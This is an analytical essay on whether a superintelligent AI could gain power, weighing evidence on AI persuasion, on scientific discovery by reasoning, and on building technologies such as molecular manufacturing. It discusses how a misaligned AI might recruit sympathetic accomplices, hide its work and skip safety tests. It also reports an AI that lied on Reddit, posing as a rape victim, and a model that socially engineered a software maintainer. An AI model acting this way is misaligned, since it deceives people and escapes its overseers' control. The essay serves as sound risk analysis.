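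The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition, but it gained signatures mainly from people who already did. This fits the idea that an AI that needs accomplices would do better to find sympathetic people than to convert opponents. But signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, and nobody has shown that sympathisers are as easy to mobilise when they could lose their jobs for doing what the AI asks.

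### Elections and the problem of attention

Vargiu and Nai describe a study, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Their preferences moved towards the AI's candidate by two to three points on a 100-point scale. One of the study's researchers told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect". In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, opinions moved by more than ten points, perhaps because people had thought less about the subject.

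Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But these results measure how strongly people support a candidate, not how they vote. Someone who moves from 30 to 33 on a scale of support for a candidate will probably still vote for the other candidate.

If AI is highly persuasive, its effects should be visible outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls predicted in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons and advertisements don't test how persuasive AI is in conversation.

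Campaigns that used chatbots to text voters provide a better comparison. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign texted 100,000 people, 170 to 340 of them would have a long conversation. Even if each of those people moved by 13 points, as in the debater experiments, average opinion among the 100,000 would move by less than 0.05 points, which is too little for any poll to detect. The field and laboratory results are therefore compatible, since the AI could be just as persuasive in both settings and still have almost no effect in the field because so few people listen.

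Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", partly because people who volunteer for them may not hold their opinions strongly. Simon cites an estimate that an AI campaign costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating the AI's messages costs almost nothing, so most of that money presumably goes to reaching people. Linch gives more weight to real-world impressions than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

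These objections are strong against the idea that AI is about to decide elections, but they are less reassuring about human control, because a misaligned AI might already work every day with the people whose help it needed. Current assistants also aren't trying to recruit their users, so the lack of visible recruits is weak evidence about what would happen if an assistant tried.

Evidence about failed campaigns is incomplete for a different reason. Tadepalli notes that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point impact scale. The report could not include operations that nobody discovered, although one that changed millions of minds would be hard to hide.

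People may become easier to persuade, rather than more wary as some hope, when they know that they are talking to a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports an experiment in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed that they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. People might argue harder about something that mattered to them.

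### Scams and covert persuasion

Tests with fake scam emails are closer to social engineering, because the reader has not agreed to listen and would lose something by complying. The security company Hoxhunt, which sends such emails to its clients' staff as training, reported in 2025 that its AI had gone from 31% less effective than its human experts to 24% more effective in two years. In an experiment with 101 people, published in late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% clicked on a link in personalised AI-written emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, and 12% clicked on one in a generic message. When Heiding and the news agency Reuters tested chatbot-written emails on 108 older volunteers in 2025, about 11% clicked.

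The rates vary widely because the emails and recipients differed, so none of them measures AI's ability in general, but they show that AI can match human specialists at a common form of deception. Even a rate of 11% might be enough for a misaligned AI. However, security teams expect some employees to click, and well-designed systems don't give an attacker access to everything after a single click.

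*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) tested AI persuasion by secretly posting AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch reports that the AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. The same model had ranked around the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test where paid raters judged written arguments. On Reddit it also lied freely, posing among other things as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

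Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, since an AI trying to gain power would lie too. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the polite, factual chatbots of the voter study as the worst case. But the experiment doesn't show whether an AI could get people's attention in the first place, because people on this forum had asked for someone to argue with them. In a 2026 test outside persuasion research, a model also used social engineering on a software maintainer.

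### Months instead of minutes

A misaligned AI might have months to persuade someone, whereas most of these experiments lasted minutes. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their first three experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after the first time. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

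A single conversation has little lasting effect, but a hundred might have more. If the lasting effects added up, ten conversations would move someone by 19 points, but if later conversations only reminded people of arguments they had already heard, the total might stay close to two points. An AI could also ask for help immediately, before its influence faded, since an accomplice only has to be willing when they act.

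There is little evidence about repeated contact, and it is mixed. In a quiz experiment reviewed by Hölbling and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered people towards right and wrong answers more successfully than paid humans did, but its influence faded over repeated rounds while the humans' did not. Players could presumably learn whether to trust it. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes longer studies by the AI Security Institute in which people sought more and more companionship from an AI while enjoying it less. People became most attached to systems that were moderately relationship-seeking. Attachment doesn't guarantee obedience, but it would hold people's attention, and it gives them a reason to do the AI favours.

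*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) tested whether an AI could use attachment to get people to comply with a request. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, a human and a language model. Near the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Forty-six per cent agreed when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human did. That is a difference of only about six people, and the request was much safer than anything a misaligned AI would want. Still, of these experiments, this one is the closest to the slow recruitment that worries safety researchers.

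Extending any of these results to a superintelligence takes a lot of guesswork. If persuasion kept rising by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, another 16 points would require ten billion times as much. But a trend among chatbots that argue about policy would not predict how persuasive a system could be if it had learned to exploit friendship, fear or ambition. The tests also involved people who were not on guard. They had no colleague to consult, no training in what to refuse, and almost nothing to lose by agreeing.

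Researchers could not ethically test how many engineers an AI could talk into a serious crime. They could get closer to an answer with long drills, similar to the fake scam emails that companies already send their own staff. Employees would agree in general terms to take part, and over several months an AI assistant would try to get some of them to grant access they should withhold. Researchers would measure how often employees refused and how often they warned someone else. An organisation would need to repeat the drill with each new model, because a team that resisted one assistant might not resist its successor.

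## How much science can be worked out by thought alone

A superintelligence that persuaded nobody might still gain power through science. The argument's third premise is that it could create technology that humans could neither match nor foresee. How quickly it could do so depends partly on how much it could discover from existing evidence, because a faster or better mind speeds up thinking more than any other part of research. Some proponents expect it to need very few experiments. Sceptics reply that reasoning alone cannot supply facts that nobody has observed.

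### A message in the stars

The best-known statement of the believers' view is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars start to brighten and dim, one star each second, in a pattern that only makes sense when seen from Earth. People record the changes as ones and zeros. When the changes stop after a month and a half, they have about four million bits, which form a grid.

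Scientists study the grid for ten years before a second one arrives. By then, one of their two leading theories is that the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space. The second grid fits this theory and rules out its rival, the third shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expected. The senders are slow and not very bright, and the story's Earth is a simulation on one of their computers. The humans pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the senders' internet, learn physics from a few papers and gain the means to act in the senders' world. All the events of the story take three days in the senders' time.

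The humans in the story represent an AI, and the senders represent us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using the evidence efficiently. He accepts that there is a limit, since one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he thinks people wrongly assume the limit must be close to what humans achieve. His benchmark is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability.

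Ruling out more theories with each observation can save a lot of data. If there are a billion possible theories, a scientist who eliminates half of the remaining ones with each observation needs about 30 observations to find the right one, while one who eliminates only a quarter needs about 72.

The story is much less realistic about speed. Its humans live through half a billion years in three of the senders' days, so they think about 60 billion times as fast as the senders. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. At a hundred times human speed, ten years of thought about one grid would take more than five weeks. In the story, it takes five thousandths of a second of the senders' time.

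### Three frames of a falling apple

In the most disputed sentence of *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky says it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but still one under direct consideration. In Newton's theory, any two masses attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance between them.

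In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined what the frames would contain. Two frames might be enough to infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object, because when it turns slightly, marks near its centre move further across the image than those near its edge. Detecting acceleration would take at least three frames. If the webcam takes thirty frames a second, a newly released apple falls about 0.5 centimetres between the first two frames and 1.6 centimetres between the next two. This difference of 1.1 centimetres is the only evidence in the frames of how the apple accelerates.

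Three positions are not enough to show that the acceleration is constant, because a path with constant acceleration can be drawn through any three. More frames would soon settle this, but each would add less information than the one before. titotal asks what could be learned from frame 2,001 that had not been learned from the first 2,000.

Many theories predict the same fall. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground might pull on everything equally, or objects might have a hidden property, like electric charge, that pulls them down. Newton's theory looks worse than these at first, because it requires an unseen body about 10^25 times as massive as the apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres below the picture.

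The video would also show no sign that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract so weakly that in one second each would move about a tenth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. The AI also couldn't tell that gravity weakens with the square of the distance rather than the cube. Over a fall of one metre, the apple's acceleration increases by about three ten-millionths under the first rule and five ten-millionths under the second. As titotal remarks, nobody measures the attraction between objects in a laboratory by accident. When Henry Cavendish did it in the 1790s, he needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

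### Why the simpler theory wins

A rule from probability theory shows what the video can and cannot do. For any two theories A and B,

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true / probability if B is true)

Einstein's and Newton's predictions for an apple falling near the Earth's surface differ by about one part in a billion. No webcam could detect that difference, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A video with a million times as many frames would still barely change them.

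The choice then depends on which theory was more probable to begin with, which in Solomonoff induction means the simpler one. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting probability, so a theory that takes 20 more bits starts about a million times less likely. Titotal considers Newton's theory clearly simpler than Einstein's. A rule that everything falls with the same constant acceleration is simpler than both, and it fits the video perfectly. The evidence that favoured Einstein came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts. During eclipses, astronomers also saw the Sun bend starlight by the amount Einstein had calculated.

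Early in the essay, titotal asks readers to study a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The programs that drew them contained neither theory of gravity, so nobody could have deduced either one from the pictures. An AI that knew nothing else would have to allow that its own images might have been made the same way.

Defenders answer that Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity, and that he expected it to rank Newton's theory higher. They also dispute which theory is simpler, because Einstein's equations are short for a mind that already knows the geometry of curved spaces, even though solving them takes far more work. The spaceship theory helps their case a little. Einstein developed general relativity from the observation that a person in a closed cabin cannot tell gravity from acceleration, so a superintelligence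 that noticed the same ambiguity might reach the theory the same way.

Read this way, the claim is probably true, but it gives the AI very little power. A long enough list of possible laws will include the right one, but it will also include an enormous number of wrong ones that fit the video just as well, and an engineer has to know which law to rely on. As titotal points out, a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without having deduced them.

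Yudkowsky's broader point, that people waste evidence, is stronger. Astronomers had known about the problem with Mercury's orbit since 1859, and Einstein explained it in 1915 without any new measurements. Other discoveries may be hidden in existing data. An actual AI would also have far more to work with than three frames, as titotal accepts, and could read about general relativity in an encyclopaedia. The limit would affect it only where nobody has yet made the observations needed to decide between the remaining theories.

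### The cost of calculating

Even an AI that knew every law of physics would also be limited by how much computing power the calculations required and by missing facts about the particular system it wanted to understand.

Sometimes the evidence does point to a single answer, but finding it takes too much computation. *Challenge*, a puzzle on the online forum LessWrong, gave readers a file and asked them to find the short program that had produced it. Its creator expected it to be extremely hard, and set it partly to show how badly people work backwards from a program's output, even when the program is simple. There are about 10^60 possible programs only 200 bits long. Solomonoff induction would consider them all, and longer ones too, but it requires infinite computing power. A real AI would have to guess which ones to try, and greater intelligence would help it guess better.

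Applying a known law can take just as much computation. Physicists have had Schrödinger's equation since 1926, and in principle it explains nearly all of chemistry. But electrons repel one another, so nobody can solve the equation for each electron separately. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. If you divide the space around them into a coarse grid of 1,000 points, a full description of the electrons takes 1,000^28, or 10^84, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Symmetries reduce the total enormously, but still leave far too many numbers for any computer to store.

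Chemists therefore use approximations. For a standard high-accuracy method called CCSD(T), the work grows as the seventh power of the size of the system:

work ∝ N^7

Doubling a molecule's size multiplies the work by 2^7, or 128. If a calculation for one molecule takes an hour, it takes more than five days for a molecule twice as large, nearly two years for one four times as large and about 240 years for one eight times as large. A computer a million times as powerful could handle a molecule only about seven times as large in the same time.

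However, that exponent depends on the method, and a superintelligence might invent a better one. Density functional theory, which is less accurate, typically scales as the third power, so doubling the size multiplies the work by only eight. For many large molecules, chemists have also greatly reduced the computation CCSD(T) needs by ignoring the weak effects that distant electrons have on one another. Such improvements probably have limits, since most complexity theorists believe the hardest problems of this type have no fast solution, even on a quantum computer.

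In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls the general problem computational irreducibility. No method of predicting an irreducible system is much faster than simulating every step. But he argues that such systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", where shortcuts exist, and that science advances by finding them. A superintelligence would be better at finding these pockets, but nobody knows how many useful ones are left.

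### What AlphaFold learned from

The most famous shortcut of this kind predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For most proteins, simulating every atom as the chain folds would take far too much computing power. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, skips the folding process and predicts the final shape, often about as accurately as a laboratory measurement. Yudkowsky has cited this success against critics who used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve the problem without planet-sized computers.

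AlphaFold avoided most of the computation, but it needed a lot of evidence. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that researchers had measured over roughly fifty years. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, measuring them again would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also uses evidence from billions of years of evolution by comparing a protein with related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded shape, because a change in one requires a matching change in the other.

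AlphaFold is less reliable where data is scarce, as with proteins that have few known relatives, and it is weaker at predicting how a protein moves or what a single mutation does to it. So it is good evidence that AI can avoid calculations that look too large to carry out, but only where there is a lot of relevant data.

Computers can produce some of that data. Chemists run accurate calculations on many small molecules, train a neural network on the results, and use the network on systems too large for the original method. An AI could do this without a laboratory. But the network would usually reproduce the errors in those calculations, and someone would have to compare its predictions with real materials to find out how serious the errors were.

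### Facts that no theory contains

A human cell contains billions of protein molecules of thousands of different kinds, and the numbers differ even between cells with identical genes. The laws of physics alone do not determine how many copies of a given protein a particular tumour cell contains at a given moment. That depends on the cell's history, so someone has to measure it. With enough computing power, an AI could work out what would happen in every possible cell, but it would still need measurements to find out which of those cells the patient had.

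Many such facts are already in print, but nobody has time to read everything. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that fish oil affects some of the same properties of the blood that are abnormal in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two findings were in separate papers, and hardly anyone had connected them. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing any experiments, and a small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients. An AI that had read every paper might find thousands of connections like this, but many would be wrong, and it would take trials to find out which.

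People may decode data and still not learn what they want to know from it. Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded ‘Alien’ Signal From Mars* describes an art project in which a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message. Volunteers took more than a year to decode the message into an image, and people still disagree about what it means because the signal didn't include the artist's intentions.

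### Mathematics needs no laboratory

An AI could still do mathematics by thought alone. A proof is correct if each step follows from earlier ones, and a computer can check this when the proof is written in a language such as Lean. Searching for a proof still takes computation, but the AI can tell whether it has succeeded without measuring anything.

AI made extraordinary progress in mathematics in 2026. It disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. In October OpenAI released hundreds more results. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he produced with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the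 most important unsolved problem in their field. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof is around 17 million lines of Lean and has passed several independent checks.

The speed of this progress matters as much as the result. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had found a smaller new result along the way. A proof followed about three months later. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, recalls that shortly before the proof, experts were suggesting that AI might be ready to prove the hypothesis by 2050.

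Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that humans still chose the problems in the September and October results and supplied the history of earlier work on them. Alpöge, an accomplished mathematician, guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. But Neuroskeptic adds that other AI agents have since produced serious proofs with no human input. Mathematics is now the clearest evidence for the argument's first premise, because it is a demanding intellectual field in which AI has done what the best humans had failed to do for over a century.

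The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a real proof has to give people insight and that these do not. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to write the argument out for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can sometimes extract the ideas later, as human experts did with an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, covered in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The objection offers little reassurance about human control, because a misaligned AI could use a true result whether or not people understood it, and would have an advantage if they did not.

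### From proofs to physics, chemistry and biology

Neuroskeptic attributes part of Claude's success to Lean. An AI can try a vast number of approaches, use Lean to check each small result, and build on the correct ones with complete confidence, leaving the failed attempts out of the final proof. In science, nobody can have complete confidence in the data, and a false step may go unnoticed for years.

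Theoretical physics is the science closest to mathematics, and AI is already very good at its calculations. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected problems that other physicists had solved but never published, so that no AI could have memorised the answers. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that each problem takes a leading human expert about a day, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. Some of its apparent mistakes turned out to be errors in the human answers. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) gives the final score as 49 out of 50 and the cost as less than $3 per problem.

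AI had scored much worse on other physics tests, largely because the tests were faulty. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that physicists from Yale and elsewhere examined 250 AI answers that graders had marked wrong and found a real physics error in only 12. On corrected questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%.

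These tests all use questions that someone has already made precise. Sous argues in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculation is worth doing. In 1983, for example, Robert Laughlin explained a strange electrical effect in very cold, thin layers of material. It was impossible to calculate the behavior of all the electrons exactly, so he guessed a formula with the right general properties, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Sous, who helped lead the Yale study, finds that AI agents still often struggle to identify the next worthwhile step in a long research project.

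According to Huxiu, by late November 2026 AI had made no major discovery in physics that physicists generally recognised. A 1,147-page AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the nuclear forces, mostly confirmed what physicists already believed. One researcher had used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new theory of quantum gravity, which would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics, but no experiment or proof checker can yet show whether it is right. As with the falling apple, an AI might produce a hundred consistent theories and have no way to choose between them.

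Faster progress is likely where experiments have produced results that theory cannot yet explain. Physicists have known since 1986 of materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures, but they still do not agree on why. An AI could test a proposed explanation against forty years of published measurements before anyone ran a new experiment.

Chemistry should benefit too, because its basic equations are known and the main difficulty is often the amount of computation needed to solve them. Better mathematics could lead directly to better approximations. In biology, Neuroskeptic observes, a missing proof almost never holds researchers back, so mathematical skill alone will not speed the field up much. Biology may still gain a good deal from the same AI systems, which can also read papers, analyse data and propose hypotheses, but it will depend more on new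 measurements.

Greater intelligence can reduce the number of measurements needed, though seldom to zero. Suppose one of 1,000 genes makes a crop resistant to a fungus. Testing the genes one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average. A scientist who could test half of the remaining genes together each time would need only ten, because ten yes-or-no results can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. If all the genes are equally likely, even a superintelligence could not reliably find the right one in fewer. It might narrow the list to eight by reading everything published about similar plants, and then three experiments would be enough. But if each experiment takes a growing season, they could still take three years.

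## From scientific insight to working technology

After scientists learn which gene protects a crop from a fungus, someone still has to breed the resistant crop and plant it before the discovery can feed anyone. Technology that could determine who wins a conflict goes through similar stages, so the argument's third premise requires a superintelligence to build things as well as understand them.

A new technology brings power when opponents cannot yet counter it. In July 1943, British bombers over Hamburg dropped millions of foil-backed paper strips, which filled German radar screens with false echoes. The strips were cheap and worked the first time. British commanders had held them back for over a year for fear that Germany would copy them, although German engineers had already discovered the same technique and kept it secret for the same reason. Within months, the German defences had adapted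 and were again shooting down large numbers of bombers. A surprise can work at once if its materials already exist, but opponents who survive it can learn from it. An AI would need either a series of such surprises or one from which people could not recover.

The atomic bomb took far longer. Physicists announced the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, accounted for roughly 4% of the cost, and the plants that produced the material for them for more than 80%. An AI that did all of Los Alamos's design work in an afternoon would still have needed the plants. Software is at the other extreme, since a finished program is already a working tool and can be copied for almost nothing.

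### A factory that builds factories

Molecular manufacturing interests proponents of the argument because it might make huge plants and workforces unnecessary. Drexler proposed it in the 1980s and worked out much of the physics in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes the programmable machine he envisages, which could fit on a desk and would turn common elements such as carbon and nitrogen into finished objects. It would guide reactive molecules into place instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid.

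Drexler calculated that such a system could make a one-kilogram object, or double its own productive equipment, in less than 10,000 seconds, which is under three hours. At that rate,

equipment after t seconds = starting equipment × 2^(t / 10,000)

A kilogram of equipment would become about 400 kilograms after one day and 160 tonnes after two. Whoever had the first working system could soon own an industry with few suppliers or workers who could obstruct it. Physical law would still limit the growth. If the equipment consisted mostly of carbon taken from the air, splitting the carbon dioxide would require at least 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. Doubling from 80 to 160 tonnes would then need about 260 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station.

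Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was Drexler's best-known critic. The two debated in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, and Smalley's objections became known as the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. Smalley argued that to control a reaction, a machine would have to control all the atoms around the place where a new bond forms, not only the atom it is adding. Because the machine's fingers would also be made of atoms, not enough fingers would fit in that space. He also argued that an atom that stuck to a finger firmly enough to be carried might not come off.

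Drexler replied that he had never proposed picking up single atoms with fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that assemble proteins in cells, already build complicated molecules without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials that technology depends on. Smalley's objections are strong against a machine that could build anything atom by atom, but weaker against Drexler's actual proposal, which covers a limited range of materials and positions whole molecules. Nobody GiveWell interviewed thought the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

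Official reviews did not settle the question either. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would eventually be. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, having seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. GiveWell notes that the Royal Society's few pages on the subject seem to address an earlier, looser version of the idea.

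### Ten months with a diamond

titotal, the physicist who analysed the falling apple, has also reviewed what happened when researchers tried to put Drexler's ideas into practice. In the early 2000s a small group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build diamond-like structures by pressing molecules into place. They hoped to finish the basic steps by 2023 and to have factories on the market by 2030. Every publication on their list was theoretical or computational, as far as titotal could tell, and only one experimental team joined them, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months the team had a few poor images of a diamond surface. Since nobody can check where an atom has landed on a surface they cannot see, the team switched to silicon, which went much better. The wider project faded away in the early 2010s.

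In one of the group's simulations, a tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface had failed four times out of five, much as Smalley might have predicted. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. But the experiment was stopped by a problem that none of this work had revealed. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its fine structure, the team had to move it to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back.

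titotal guesses that at the current rate of research the technology is at least 60 years away, if it is possible at all. Its supporters have been too optimistic before. Yudkowsky, for example, guessed in 1999 that it would arrive by 2010.

The failure is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because one team spent less than a year on the problem. One commenter on titotal's review adds that Drexler deliberately chose diamond as a hard test case and expected other materials to be easier. The failure is better evidence about where such projects get stuck, because the obstacle was a practical detail that experts in the theory had not foreseen and that people learned about by trying.

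Another commenter asked titotal to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers, with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computing power and no useful experiments. The commenter gave them about a 40% chance of success. Such a team could prepare for every difficulty it could imagine, but without knowing which ones were real. As in the search for the crop's resistance gene, thinking could greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but probably not to zero.

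### What living cells prove

Yudkowsky has often used microscopic self-copying machines, tougher than living cells, to illustrate how a superintelligence could defeat humanity without an army. He calls this a lower bound, because a mind that much smarter than ours might find something better. When critics doubt that the machines are feasible, he points to algae, which are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across that copy themselves from ordinary materials. He takes them as proof that physics allows microscopic self-copying machines.

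Yudkowsky also argues that evolution is a poor design process. It works by small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears, so it rarely finds designs that need several new parts at once. For example, a freely turning wheel and its bearing are useless without each other. Yudkowsky counts only three known cases of such wheels evolving, while human engineers use them everywhere. Since evolution so rarely produced such a useful design, he expects that machines could be much better than cells.

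Part of the dispute was about chemistry. Yudkowsky had said that proteins stay together through weak forces, comparable to static cling, instead of the strong covalent bonds found in diamond. titotal objected that covalent bonds form the backbone of every protein, and that weaker forces mostly keep its folds in shape. Yudkowsky answered that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints, and withdrew one of his phrasings. titotal also sees an advantage in weak bonds, because they let an enzyme hold a molecule and then release it, which the simulated diamond tool usually failed to do.

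Living things prove that self-copying machines are possible, but we can't infer from them how quickly anyone could build a better kind. Evolution had more than three billion years of trial and error on a whole planet. A superintelligence would search far more efficiently, but nobody can estimate how much more.

Yudkowsky says the wider argument does not depend on this technology, and logically he is right, since an AI might gain power in some other way. But people who found the argument more convincing because of this example should be somewhat less confident if the example fails. Its failure would most weaken scenarios in which humanity gets no warning, because without something like molecular manufacturing, an AI that wanted to do without people would need mines, power stations, chip factories and robots, all of which are hard to hide.

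### Amodei's five limits

The obstacles to molecular manufacturing also affect research in general. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay that introduced the "country of geniuses", Amodei rejects both the extreme view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the opposite extreme that it would add very little. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve and suggests ways around most of them.

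| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Laboratory methods that replace live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Human metabolism has too many interacting parts to isolate one | Tools that measure or change one part precisely |
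| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements slow clinical trials | Better-run trials, or places with simpler rules |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expects all five limits to constrain intelligence at first, but thinks it will get round more and more of them over time, apart from physical law. In biology, he estimates that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field. Small numbers of talented people make most of these discoveries, often long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

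Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in ten, but very sceptical about 100 years in one. Both would be a hundredfold acceleration, but some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If each takes three months, ten years leave time for forty in a row, and one year for only four.

Running experiments side by side can reduce the number of rounds needed. Suppose a process works at only one of a million settings of a dial, and each test shows whether the setting was too high or too low. A laboratory that runs nine tests at once narrows the range tenfold each round and needs six rounds. One that runs 999 at once narrows it a thousandfold and needs two. If each round takes three months, the second laboratory finishes in six months and the first in eighteen. But the second runs 1,998 tests instead of 54, so it needs far more equipment and material.

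Some readers think Amodei gives the limits too much weight. In *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone can be confident there are no ways to speed up or avoid most of these limits. Another, in a copy of the same discussion, suggests that nanotechnology would make experiments much faster, and that human-like robots alone could speed them up at least tenfold. The point about robots is reasonable, but the one about nanotechnology is circular, because an AI would have to develop the first working version at the old speed.

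The limits also affect a misaligned AI differently. Amodei includes laws and the avoidance of harm among the human constraints, and says that an AI with good aims would respect them. A misaligned AI might skip safety tests, ignore permits and accept accidents. But it might also have to hide its work, and then it couldn't openly use laboratories, suppliers and skilled staff. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much equipment the project needs.

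### Ideas that wait for experiments

Today's AI already produces ideas faster than people can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

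Scientists who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of these scientists spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's work. Hall also warns that the survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

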